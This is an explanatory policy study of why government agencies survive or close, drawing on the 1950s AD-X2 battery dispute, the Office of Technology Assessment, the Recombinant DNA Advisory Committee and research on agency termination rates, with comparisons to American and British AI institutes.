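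Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer and former bulldozer operator, sold an additive called AD-X2 from Oakland, California. The Bureau's chemists found that it was almost entirely sodium and magnesium sulfates, two common salts that had already failed in other additives. From 1948, Ritchie and his consultant, the retired Berkeley chemist Merle Randall, asked the Bureau to exempt AD-X2 from the circular because nobody there had tested it. The Bureau's battery expert, George Vinal, refused to test it, citing the rule on commercial products. He tested it anyway in January 1949, alongside another additive, and kept the result inside the Bureau.

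In 1950, the National Better Business Bureau, a private group that campaigned against misleading advertisements, asked the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) for permission to publish its findings on AD-X2. The NBS director, Edward Condon, agreed, and the group distributed 50,000 copies of a bulletin naming the product. In its chapter on the dispute, NIST concludes that NBS followed its policy throughout, but also describes Condon's permission as a departure from that policy. Ritchie therefore had at least one fair complaint, whether or not his powder worked.

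The Bureau published its own results in January 1951, identifying AD-X2 only by a code letter. Ritchie's sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of that year to $40,000 in the fourth. He asked his distributors to write to their senators, and 28 senators and one representative wrote to the Bureau in the second half of the year. By early 1952, several federal agencies and a congressional committee had also requested new tests, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024).

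### A test that both sides would accept

Allen Astin, who had taken over from Condon, tried to settle the matter by letting Ritchie propose the test procedure. Half the batteries, chosen at random, received AD-X2. Only Astin knew which ones, so the scientists taking the measurements could not favor either group. Afterward, a panel that included Ritchie's representatives examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart.

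The untreated batteries were essential because AD-X2's instructions told customers to clean the battery posts, top up the fluid and charge slowly, all of which can help a weak battery without any additive. Martin (2025), a historian of science at Durham University, reports that the Bureau's staff explained Ritchie's many satisfied customers this way. A manager who treated every battery in a fleet would see some recover and could easily credit the powder.

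Ritchie rejected the result because the Bureau had changed his procedure for diluting the acid. The procedure called for replacing some acid with water whenever the fluid became too dense. But the additive made the fluid slightly denser, so technicians might have diluted only the treated batteries, which would have spoiled the comparison. The Bureau therefore raised the density limit and decided to dilute either both groups or neither. Astin thought Ritchie had agreed to this, but they had put nothing in writing, and Ritchie later called the change a "ruinous deviation".

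In December 1952, the staff of the Senate's small business committee released the results of separate experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Keith Laidler, a chemist who had worked for Ritchie and was now advising the committee, said the results completely supported Ritchie's claims. MIT itself had reached no conclusion about the product's commercial value. Its team had used very weak acid, found only in nearly flat batteries. The Bureau checked eight of the reported effects and could reproduce only one, the smaller bubbles that treated batteries gave off while charging. But to newspaper readers, two of the country's best laboratories seemed to disagree.

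### Weeks dismisses the director

On February 24, 1953, the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders, marked "Fraudulent". President Eisenhower had taken office a month earlier. His Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks, was a banker and manufacturer who had promised to improve the climate for business. He was also a director of a company that had used AD-X2 and liked it. Weeks asked the Postmaster General to lift the fraud order, which was suspended after three days.

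Weeks had asked an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, to investigate the Bureau. On March 4, Sheaffer ordered it to stop giving the public information about battery additives. A department official then told the Bureau to burn its copies of the 1951 circular but settled for locking them away. The head of the Bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data. NIST could find no sign that the department ever lifted the ban. The Bureau's full account of its tests, *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), is marked "administratively restricted", which may have been routine. A stamp on it shows that NIST's director approved it for public release in October 2015.

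On March 24, Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation, and Astin submitted it. A week later, Weeks told senators that the Bureau had not been "sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place". Many people took this to mean that scientists should reach the conclusions businessmen wanted. But Weeks also argued, more persuasively, that the Bureau could ruin a small company even with no regulatory power, because other agencies would act on its findings.

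On the day the news broke, the physicist F. Wheeler Loomis telephoned Enrico Fermi, president of the American Physical Society, to ask for a response. The society soon warned that the affair would make it harder for the government to recruit scientists. On April 3, Bureau employees found two dozen carnations at the gates with a card in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions, according to History Today's *AD-X2*. As many as 400 employees threatened to resign. The head of the Bureau's weapons work warned that losing his staff could set back the national guided missile program.

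Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, had the most leverage over Weeks, who had promised senators an expert review of the Bureau and also wanted the Academy to examine the battery tests. Bronk refused unless Astin stayed for the time being. Weeks agreed on April 17, the day before Astin's resignation was to take effect.

In June, Astin testified for about eight hours before the small business committee. Its Republican members could not believe that so many experienced businessmen would keep buying a useless product, and Astin did not change their minds. He did impress them as an honest official, and Martin notes that the chairman, Edward Thye, told Astin he would like to have him as a friend.

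Weeks then asked the Bureau's Visiting Committee, a group of outside scientists that included Bronk, to suggest candidates for director. The committee unanimously recommended Astin. Weeks reinstated him in late August and put the Bureau under a different assistant secretary, who had opposed the dismissal.

The Academy's committee on the battery tests, led by Zay Jeffries, a retired vice president of General Electric, reported on October 30, about two months after Astin regained his job. According to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953), the committee found the Bureau's work "excellent" and the evidence sufficient to support the Bureau's view that AD-X2 was without merit.

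### The price of reinstatement

On September 27, the Bureau lost its four weapons divisions to the Army and Navy. Physics Today's *NBS Loses Four Divisions* (1953) put the number of staff affected at about 1,600, but NIST's *The Crucial Decade* reports that this many went to the Army alone and more than 400 others went to the Navy. The divisions accounted for over half of the Bureau's $50 million budget. The Bureau's staff fell from almost 4,600 to 2,800 by the end of 1954.

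The transfer was probably not a punishment, though it may look like one. A second committee, led by Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had made it their main recommendation. The committee admired the Bureau and thought that weapons work had crowded out its research on measurement. The Korean War, which had brought in much of that work, had also just ended.

The fall in the Bureau's own appropriation was arguably more harmful. According to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*, it dropped from $8.7 million in 1950 to $7.4 million in 1953, and Congress then cut it to $5.7 million for 1954. The dispute can't explain the whole decline, which began before Astin became director. Some congressmen also thought the Bureau could get more money from the military. With the weapons work gone and Kelly arguing the Bureau's case before Congress, the appropriation recovered to $8.4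 million by 1957.

Kelly's committee also recommended that, for tests of commercial products, the Bureau's director keep control of the technical work and the secretary decide matters of policy. This was supposed to keep the scientists out of political fights, but it also gave the department more say over the kind of work that had caused the dispute. The Bureau continued to test battery additives until 1957 and eventually stopped testing commercial products altogether. Caution was probably only one reason, because the committee also thought routine testing wasted skilled people's time.

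The Bureau ran one long trial of AD-X2, starting in July 1953 at the Jeffries committee's request. It put the additive in three of six battery cells in its own power supply and kept all six in normal use. After ten and a half years, the treated cells had on average only 3.5 percent of the capacity of the untreated ones. Three treated cells are too few to prove that the additive did harm, but the trial was close to the practical test the senators had wanted.

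If the dispute left NIST with a lasting reluctance to judge brands, it would be a plausible case of imprinting from a crisis long after the agency's founding. But the AI center names the Chinese models it criticizes in its reports, which is evidence against such reluctance, at least for foreign products.

### What protected the Bureau

The 1901 act gave Astin little protection. The Senate had confirmed him less than a year earlier, but the president could still remove him at any time, and Sheaffer could stop the circulars without going to Congress. Astin told the senators that the law authorized the Bureau to publish material of public interest, but it did not require the Bureau to do so. The law did help the Bureau by providing for the Visiting Committee, which gave outside scientists an official channel to Weeks. Weeks wanted to change the Bureau rather than abolish it, so the dispute does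 not show how well a statute protects an agency from abolition.

The Bureau's reputation was more useful, though not with every audience. Fifty years of careful measurement had won the trust of scientists and much of the press, as Carpenter's theory would predict. That record did not persuade Weeks in February or Thye in June, because they gave more weight to the experience of businessmen. The Bureau's reputation began to protect Astin only when people who valued it had something Weeks needed.

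Condon's departure supports this reading. In 1948, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Un-American Activities called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security" without giving him a hearing. He led the same statutory body as Astin, and 150 leading scientists, including eight Nobel laureates, attended a dinner in his honor, but the accusations continued and he resigned in 1951. He cited money, though NIST concludes that the accusations were a major factor. Unlike Weeks, Condon's accusers did not need the Academy's help. Astin was also a quiet man with no known political cause, and Martin suggests that a different director might not have survived.

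The weakness of Ritchie's case also mattered, but less than one might expect. If the Academy had found serious errors in the tests, Weeks would have had good grounds to dismiss Astin again. But the Bureau never won the argument about AD-X2 outside the scientific world. The Post Office canceled its fraud order in August 1953. An examiner at the Federal Trade Commission later decided that users' testimony balanced the laboratory evidence, and the commission dropped its case in 1956. Martin calls the scientists' success a political and institutional victory, not a factual one, and the timing of Astin's reinstatement supports this view.

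In 2026 the American AI center, which is in the same department, received a similar order to stop publishing. It also changed directors twice that year. Its defenders are in a harder position than Astin's were. Anyone could buy AD-X2, and MIT could run its own experiments on it, so scientists did not have to take the Bureau's word. The Bureau's main results had also been public for two years when Sheaffer locked up the circulars. Outsiders can repeat some tests on an AI model after its release, but they can't repeat a classified test or examine a model that only its developer and the government have. A modern Jeffries committee would need security clearances and the developers' cooperation to judge the quality of the center's work.

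## The Office of Technology Assessment and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

Two American bodies from the 1970s are a better test than the Bureau of whether a statute protects an agency from closure. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on new technology, had its own statute, but Congress closed it after less than 22 years. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) reviewed genetic engineering experiments for more than 44 years with only a charter from the health department.

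### An office for Congress

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) largely because it distrusted the president's experts. Around 1970, members had to vote on antimissile systems, supersonic airliners and the space program, often relying on figures from the agencies that wanted the money. Republican congressman Charles Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by those agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

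*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (U.S. Congress, 1972) directed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to identify early the likely benefits and harms of technology. OTA could demand information from any federal agency, and its board could subpoena witnesses. But OTA had no power to regulate, and the act barred it from running laboratories or test facilities, so its staff assessed evidence that others had produced.

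The act gave control to a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The board appointed a director for six years but could remove him sooner. Committee chairs, the board or the director could start a study. Congress authorized up to $5 million for the first two years and "such sums as may be necessary" after that, so the office would have to ask for money every year.

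### The Kennedy dispute and the reforms

OTA faced accusations of partisanship despite its evenly divided board. It opened in January 1974 under Emilio Daddario, the former Democratic congressman who had first proposed it, and several board members placed their own aides on its staff. According to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, this led to a crisis in 1977, when Senator Edward Kennedy chaired the board. Daddario resigned abruptly in May, and newspapers reported that Kennedy had forced him out to make room for a longtime aide. A Republican quit the board a week later, calling it a "one-man operation". Kennedy and Daddario both denied the story, but it confirmed what many conservatives already believed.

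The next director, Russell Peterson, a chemist and former Republican governor, took the job on the understanding that he could hire and fire, and he ended the patronage. By his own account, when a senator threatened to cut his budget in half, he replied that he would prefer "half the budget and a credible organization". He did not need to amend the act, which let the director appoint staff under whatever policies the board set and so had permitted the patronage as well.

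Peterson resigned early in 1979 after a quarrel with Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican who objected to a planned study of population growth that would discuss contraception. His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, ran the office for more than a decade and made neutrality its main strategy. OTA's reports set out several policy options without recommending one. For each study, the staff assembled a panel that included people on opposing sides of the question, and the board had to approve the project before it began. Most requests had the support of both the chairman and the senior minority member of a committee.

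### What the office produced

OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at between 130 and 143 for most of the agency's existence, though contractors brought the total to around 200 in the 1990s. In its last *Annual Report to the Congress* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996), the office counted 755 reports. A full assessment usually took one to two years and, according to The New Atlantis, cost around half a million dollars.

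Some reports had clear effects. In 1983 OTA reviewed the research on lie detectors and found no scientific basis for using them to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress restricted that use by private employers. Republican congressman James Walsh said another study, of the Social Security Administration's plan to buy new computers, helped save $368 million, almost 17 times OTA's annual budget. OTA's supporters quoted such figures when they were trying to save the office, so they probably chose the most favorable ones.

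The office's work on missile defense did the most damage to its standing with Republicans. In 1984, a year after President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles, OTA published a paper by a contract physicist, who judged the chance of a successful defense too remote to be a basis for national policy. The paper had not gone through the usual advisory panel, so critics could fairly complain about procedure. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a paper that accused some OTA staff of wanting to discredit the program but praised the office's quality controls as a whole. Two later OTA reports went through fuller review and were also pessimistic.

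Lasting resentment over missile defense cannot fully explain OTA's closure. In 1995 Curt Weldon, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on military research, told the House that OTA's studies had helped justify adding $800 million for missile defense. Hatch had also become one of the office's defenders. According to Carpenter's theory, such support from people who agreed on little else should have protected the agency.

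### The votes of 1995

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising smaller government, and the next month the party's senators voted to recommend closing OTA. Closing it would save little, because OTA received less than 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself and its support agencies. But the leaders wanted to show that they would cut their own institution first, and OTA was a whole agency they could abolish.

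Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, acknowledged that OTA's work was good but argued that it duplicated that of other bodies, such as the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In the Senate, Connie Mack said that Congress could get the same information from outside for free. According to the Congressional Record (1995), he also complained that OTA had never studied the superconducting super collider, a huge particle accelerator that Congress had debated for years. Senator Ernest Hollings replied that OTA could not study it because the committee chairmen, who already favored the project, had not asked.

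The argument that OTA duplicated other agencies' work was fairly weak. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which recommended closing OTA, wrote that its methods and purposes were "quite different" from those of the Congressional Research Service and that merging the two would harm the Research Service. Critics had a better case that OTA was too slow. A two-year assessment could arrive after the Congress that requested it had ended, and Robert Walker, the chairman of the House science committee, said that reports often came well after the decision. OTA's supporters replied that its briefings and testimony were quicker, and that a careful study of a hard question takes time.

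The House voted three times on Republican Amo Houghton's plan to keep OTA running inside the Library of Congress with $15 million. *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), from the American Institute of Physics, gives the results. On June 21, members accepted Houghton's wording 228 to 201. They then rejected the amended proposal 214 to 213, after party leaders pressed Republicans to oppose it. The presiding officer closed that vote while two members were hurrying down the aisle to vote for the proposal. After an uproar, the leaders allowed another vote the next day, and the plan passed 220 to 204. According to the Congressional Research Service's history, Houghton's amendment did not pass, but the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows that it did.

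House rules on the bill had forced Houghton to take the money from elsewhere in the bill, and he took $16.5 million from the Library. This made the Library an opponent, though it had no quarrel with OTA. Houghton intended to restore the sum later, but the Librarian of Congress doubted that he could and advised members to vote against him. Packard warned that the Library would have to leave a quarter of its new holdings uncataloged.

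In July, Hollings, Hatch and others tried to save OTA in the Senate with a similar proposal, paying for it with small cuts to the other support agencies. They lost 54 to 45, AIP reported. Negotiators from the two houses then had to settle the difference. A last amendment to fund the office failed on a tied vote, and the negotiators agreed on July 27 to close it, according to AIP's *Recent Developments and Updates* (1995). OTA closed on September 29, having finished 61 reports in its final year.

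Congress never repealed the act, and a quarter of a century later the U.S. Code's *Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) still contained the section creating the office. This gave supporters a small advantage, because they needed only an appropriation to revive the office. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for that purpose, but the final law included no money for it.

### Guidelines with the force of a grant

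The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) began with a request from scientists. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally give a common gut bacterium genes that produce toxins or cause tumors. In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to postpone the most worrying experiments. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up a committee to evaluate the hazards and write guidelines.

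The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare chartered the committee that October, using his general powers over medical research. Under a 1972 law on advisory committees, the charter would lapse after two years unless the department renewed it, so the committee had little formal security. It could only advise NIH's director, who made the decisions.

The committee first met in February 1975, the day after an international conference at Asilomar, California, where scientists had agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions matched to the risk. The committee turned that principle into detailed rules, which NIH issued in June 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed facilities like those used for the deadliest viruses. They also set levels of biological containment, which required bacteria too weak to survive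 outside the laboratory. For one intermediate level, no more than one in 100 million of the altered organisms could survive in natural conditions. NIH banned some experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment.

No statute made these rules binding, so NIH wrote them into the terms of its grants. A university had to set up a committee to check its researchers' work, and NIH could withdraw funding if the researchers broke the rules. Most academic biologists depended on NIH funding, so this was a serious threat. In 1980, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval. He lost federal grants and had to resign as head of his department.

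Companies without federal grants were outside this system. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none passed. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone within its limits. Elsewhere companies mostly complied voluntarily, and in 1980 NIH added a formal procedure for them to submit plans without disclosing trade secrets. Ignoring accepted precautions would have weakened a company's defense if an accident led to a lawsuit, and open defiance might have revived the bills. The threat of legislation had put similar pressure on British drug companies under Dunlop.

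### A shrinking remit

RAC's original work became less important because the dangers seemed smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared. In one set of experiments, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The viral DNA proved far less infectious inside the bacteria than on its own. No laboratory accident with recombinant DNA caused an epidemic. NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from the end of 1978 and handed most reviews to the universities' own committees. The fear that had shaped the original rules therefore had much less influence within a few years, which is evidence against imprinting.

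The committee lost other work to agencies that had legal powers. In 1983 NIH approved a plan by Berkeley scientists to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and a federal judge stopped the field test because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. In 1986 the White House divided oversight of biotechnology products among existing regulators. The Environmental Protection Agency, which could act under pesticide law, took responsibility for microbes like these.

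By then RAC had taken up gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells. In 1985 it published questions for researchers to answer, and it later reviewed the first approved treatment, given in 1990 to a four-year-old girl with a severe immune disorder. The members included ethicists and lawyers as well as scientists, and they discussed each proposal in public. This gave the committee a reputation for openness that few regulators had.

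The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to clear every trial. Its authority came from statutes and, unlike the committee's, applied to all researchers, whether or not they had federal money. FDA reviewers worked largely in private because the law protected companies' commercial information. Researchers could have to answer similar questions in both reviews, and companies and AIDS activists complained about the delay.

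In 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing RAC. Many who responded wanted to keep a public forum, so in 1997 he instead reduced the committee from 25 members to 15 and ended its role in approving trials. It would still discuss the most novel trials in public. The committee survived because outsiders valued it, as Carpenter's theory would predict, but they could not preserve its power once the FDA was approving trials.

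The limits of the new arrangement became clear in September 1999, when Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then asked researchers who used the same type of virus to report any serious harm to their patients. They reported 691 cases, of which only 39 had reached NIH promptly, as its guidelines required. Researchers had evidently felt freer to ignore the reporting rules than one would expect if their trials had depended on compliance. However, some of the cases predated the loss of the approval role, so the figures don't prove that this loss caused the underreporting. NIH then required researchers to finish any public review by RAC before enrolling patients.

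Gene therapy gradually became more routine. In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, advised NIH to use RAC only for exceptional trials that other reviewers could not assess adequately. In April 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials and renamed and rechartered it as the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which advises on emerging biotechnologies in general. The laboratory guidelines still apply through the terms of grants.

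### Who could do without them

The main difference between RAC and OTA was the consequence of ignoring their work. Until 1997, a researcher with NIH money could not legally ignore RAC's review without risking the grant, while a member of Congress could vote on a fusion reactor without reading OTA's report on fusion. *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), an essay in the libertarian Cato Institute's journal Cato Unbound, quotes the political scientist Bruce Bimber's judgment that OTA's contribution was less "formalized or institutionalized" than those of its sister agencies.

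Within minutes of the House's final vote on OTA, William Clinger, who had supported OTA, asked for another $1.1 million for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Congress had just passed a law allowing members to object to bills that imposed large costs on states and cities, and the procedure needed CBO's estimates. Packard, who wanted to close OTA, said he would not actively oppose the request. OTA's neutrality had made its reports acceptable to both parties, but unlike CBO's estimates, they were not needed for any step in lawmaking.

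The two bodies were also funded differently. OTA had its own line in an annual appropriations bill, so its opponents could close it by removing that line. RAC's modest costs were part of NIH's much larger budget, and Congress never had to vote on them separately. This protected the committee from Congress but left it dependent on NIH's director, who could take away its powers without a new law, as Varmus did. One more vote in the conference committee might have kept OTA open at a reduced size, so closure was not inevitable for a body of its kind.

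Congress revived technology assessment through GAO without passing a new act or repealing the one that created OTA. In 2001 it told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and by 2020 GAO had published 16 assessments. In 2019 GAO created a dedicated science and technology team of 49 people, with plans to expand it to as many as 140, close to OTA's old limit of 143. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had given GAO no specific statutory authority for this work and had directed it through the reports that accompany spending bills.

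## Do agencies without a statute die sooner?

Political scientists have recorded when hundreds of US agencies began and ended, and those created by Congress have generally outlived those created by presidents and departments. It is less clear how much of that difference the statutes caused. There are also exceptions to the pattern. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had only a charter, lasted twice as long as the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed despite its statute.

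### Measuring the risk

Researchers estimate a hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that an agency open at the start of a year will end during it. They use this instead of an average lifespan because many agencies are still open, and this lets them include each year those agencies have survived so far.

The effect of a modest difference in the hazard rate compounds over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agencies with a statute have a hazard of 3 percent a year and agencies without one have a hazard of 6 percent. If the hazard *h* stays constant, the share of agencies that survive *t* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

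| Years since founding | Survivors at 3% a year | Survivors at 6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 94% |
| 5 | 86% | 73% |
| 10 | 74% | 54% |
| 20 | 54% | 29% |

Someone who watched a few dozen agencies for a year would probably not notice the difference. After twenty years, more than half of the first group would remain, but fewer than a third of the second.

### Counting American agencies

Herbert Kaufman made the first large count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He compared the agencies inside the executive departments in 1923 with those of 1973 and found that about 15 percent of the 1923 group had ended. Across both years he identified 421 agencies, of which 27 had ended. He saw no difference in survival between agencies created by statute and those created by the executive.

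Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they were. An agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 would appear in neither of his lists, so he missed many of the shortest-lived agencies. If agencies without a statute tended to close early, he would also have underestimated their disadvantage.

David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) avoided this problem by using the government's official manual to find agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, including those that had since closed. Of the 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59 percent, although the paper reports 62 percent. The agencies had existed for about 6,550 years in total, so an agency's average risk of ending was just under 4 percent a year.

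Lewis then used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies an agency's risk of ending in a given year. He controlled for war, unemployment, party control, whether an agency was meant to be temporary, and whether it had its own line in the budget. Contrary to Kaufman's result, statutory agencies were about half as likely to end in a given year as agencies created by the executive. The estimated multiplier was 0.48, with a plausible range of about 0.37 to 0.63 based on the standard error.

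An agency's hazard of termination was also about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the founding president, and about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress. The American AI center began under a Democratic president and a divided Congress. In January 2025 it faced a Republican president and a Republican Congress, which on these estimates roughly tripled its risk.

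In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) used nearly the same data, covering 423 agencies, 250 of which had ended, to examine whether arrangements that limit a president's control also help an agency last. In his simulations, a statute raised an agency's chance of surviving fifteen years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and fifty years by 20 to 30 points. Agencies also lasted longer if their heads had fixed terms, if the law required members from both parties, or if they bypassed the White House's normal budget review.

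The obvious explanation is that Congress finds it hard to pass a law closing an agency. Lewis thought Congress also has less reason to close an agency that the president can't easily redirect, because such an agency should stay closer to what Congress wants. He had to assume that it stays closer, since he had no measure of agencies' policies. In support, he pointed out that agencies with fixed terms or party-balance rules lasted longer, even though these features do little to make abolition harder. The result was fairly strong for party balance but weak for fixed terms.

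An agency's work also affected its survival. Lewis estimated that a regulatory agency had a 48 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 25 percent for other agencies. The British and American AI institutes are not regulators, so a statute that only continued their present work would not put them in the longer-lived group.

### How the risk changes with age

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that an agency's risk of being closed starts low, rises as failures accumulate, and then falls. In their account, politicians learn about an agency mainly from occasional scandals and failures. Because closing it is expensive and hard to reverse, they wait until they have seen enough bad news. The risk later falls because most of the agencies that remain are ones politicians are content to keep. Many scholars had previously believed that an agency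 was most vulnerable when it was new, because it hadn't yet won supporters.

They tested this on 398 agencies, 227 of which had ended, and excluded any meant to be temporary. The risk rose and then fell, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. They put it at five years in their summary and twelve in their conclusion, and in one model they could not distinguish the second year from the fifth. Both AI institutes turned three in November 2026, so their riskiest years may be now or still to come.

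Carpenter and Lewis also separated several kinds of executive action, which is useful here because both AI institutes came from departmental decisions. Compared with agencies created by a president's executive order, the hazard was about 32 percent lower for those created by departmental order, 57 percent lower for those created by reorganization plan, and 65 percent lower for those created by statute. The hazard for agencies created by statute was therefore roughly half that for agencies created by departmental order. The difference between departmental and executive orders is the least certain of these results, because it was not statistically significant in every model and agencies created by executive order supplied only about 9 percent of the data.

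A reorganization plan was a president's proposal that, for most of the period, took effect unless Congress stopped it. Presidents lost this authority at the end of 1984 (Congressional Research Service, 2012). The executive branch created some well-known agencies that have lasted, including the Environmental Protection Agency, which President Nixon created by such a plan in 1970, and the FBI, which an attorney general set up in 1908.

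### What counts as an ending

Governments usually keep a task when they close the agency that did it. In 1995 Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission but gave its remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis counted this as an ending because he wanted to know how long organizations last. He also counted mergers that an agency's supporters welcomed, such as the one that combined four narcotics agencies into the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agency listed as "ended" in these figures therefore did not necessarily fail or lose a political fight.

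Lewis did not count a new name alone as the end of an agency, either in his own study or in his later work with Carpenter, but another researcher could reasonably count it. The choice makes a large difference for the American AI center, whose name has changed twice.

| What counts as an ending | June 2025 renaming | Fall 2026 renaming |
|---|---|---|
| A new name | Ended | Ended |
| A new name, location and function (Lewis) | Alive, because it stayed in NIST | Alive |
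| A new name, functions, staff and organization (Carpenter and Lewis) | Probably alive, because only the name and some tasks clearly changed | Alive |

If a change of name counts as an ending, the center has ended twice, after about 19 months and then about 16. The British body ended three times between April 2023 and February 2025, counting the two taskforces that came before the institute. A study that used this definition would find that bodies without a statute have very short lives, but it would mostly measure how easily ministers can rename them. A statute usually fixes an agency's name, so the definition would make statutory agencies look longer-lived.

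An agency's beginning is just as hard to define as its end. Lewis treated an agency as new if it had a new name and different functions, even if it had absorbed an older one. The National Archives and Records Service of 1949 therefore counted as new, although it kept much of the earlier National Archives' character. By that rule, one could argue that a new American center began in June 2025, even though the old one had not met the test for ending.

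The center would probably not appear in these datasets, because it is a small unit inside a research laboratory and Lewis excluded advisory bodies, research institutions, and offices too small to be listed in the government manual. His results come mostly from larger agencies. Dependence on a host could make the center either more or less likely to survive than those agencies, as with the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee.

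### Which agencies get a statute

Presidents and legislators choose how to create each agency, which creates a selection problem: agencies created by statute may differ from the others in ways that also affect survival. A president might use an executive order for a hurried experiment, or for a project that could not win a majority in Congress. Such a project could end early because it was weak, and a statute might not have saved it.

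In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and Lewis found that presidents created more agencies on their own when Congress had difficulty passing laws, and that these agencies had fewer protections against presidential control. Agencies without a statute therefore tend to start in different political conditions from those with one, and they often lack other arrangements that might help them last.

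Selection could in principle produce the whole difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that well-supported agencies have a 2 percent chance of ending each year and poorly supported ones 6 percent, whatever their legal form. If 90 percent of new statutory agencies are well supported but only 30 percent of the others are, the average yearly chance at founding will be 2.4 percent for statutory agencies and 4.8 percent for the others. Statutory agencies would then appear half as likely to end, even though the statute had no effect. But this requires quite extreme differences in support, and milder ones would explain only part of the result.

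Lewis tried to deal with the problem by allowing for political conditions at an agency's founding and the kind of work it did. He also repeated the analysis without temporary agencies. Agencies with a statute still lasted longer, so their advantage isn't simply a result of comparing permanent bodies with emergency ones. But he acknowledged that he had no direct measure of how strongly an agency's clients supported it, and this may be the most important difference.

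The bias could also run the other way. Congress tends to insulate an agency when it expects a future president to dislike the agency's work, so some statutory agencies may have had more powerful enemies from the start. If so, the comparison understates how much their statutes helped. The bias from weak projects being set up without statutes is probably larger, but these studies can't confirm that.

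### British agencies

The closest British evidence comes from executive agencies, which are separately managed units of government departments, usually without a statute of their own. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues) examines how long these agencies survived between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget had some protection.

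Missing performance targets did not make an agency more likely to close, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they succeeded. This is some evidence against the idea that good work protects an agency, although meeting a target is not the same as having a strong reputation. The AI institute has many of the characteristics that James and colleagues associated with a higher risk of closure. An earlier government created it, it gets a lot of attention, and it depends on public money. Two later governments have nevertheless kept it and promised it more funding.

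Greasley and Hanretty (2016) found that executive non-departmental public bodies, which carry out government work at some distance from ministers, lasted longer than most other kinds of British arm's-length body. So did non-ministerial departments, which no minister heads. Peter Kyle's abandoned plan to move the AI institute to arm's length might therefore have helped it survive. However, the study's result concerns organizational form and does not isolate the effect of a statute.

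Greasley and Hanretty also found that heavily indebted governments closed more agencies, whereas Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large. Carpenter and Lewis attributed this to the upfront cost of closing an agency, which a government short of cash would rather avoid. British ministers may find closures cheaper or politically easier, but the studies also used different measures, since a deficit is one year's borrowing and debt is the total built up over time.

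O'Leary (2015) studied the coalition government's October 2010 plan to cut the number of public bodies. Advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be listed for abolition or merger. Unlike James and colleagues, he found no significant effect of political turnover. This may be because he studied a single government's intentions, while they studied endings over more than two decades.

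### The Peace Corps and USAID

President Kennedy created the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers to work abroad, by executive order on March 1, 1961. The first volunteers left for Ghana that August, and Congress passed the Peace Corps Act in September. The order let Kennedy start quickly and let Congress see a working program before it voted.

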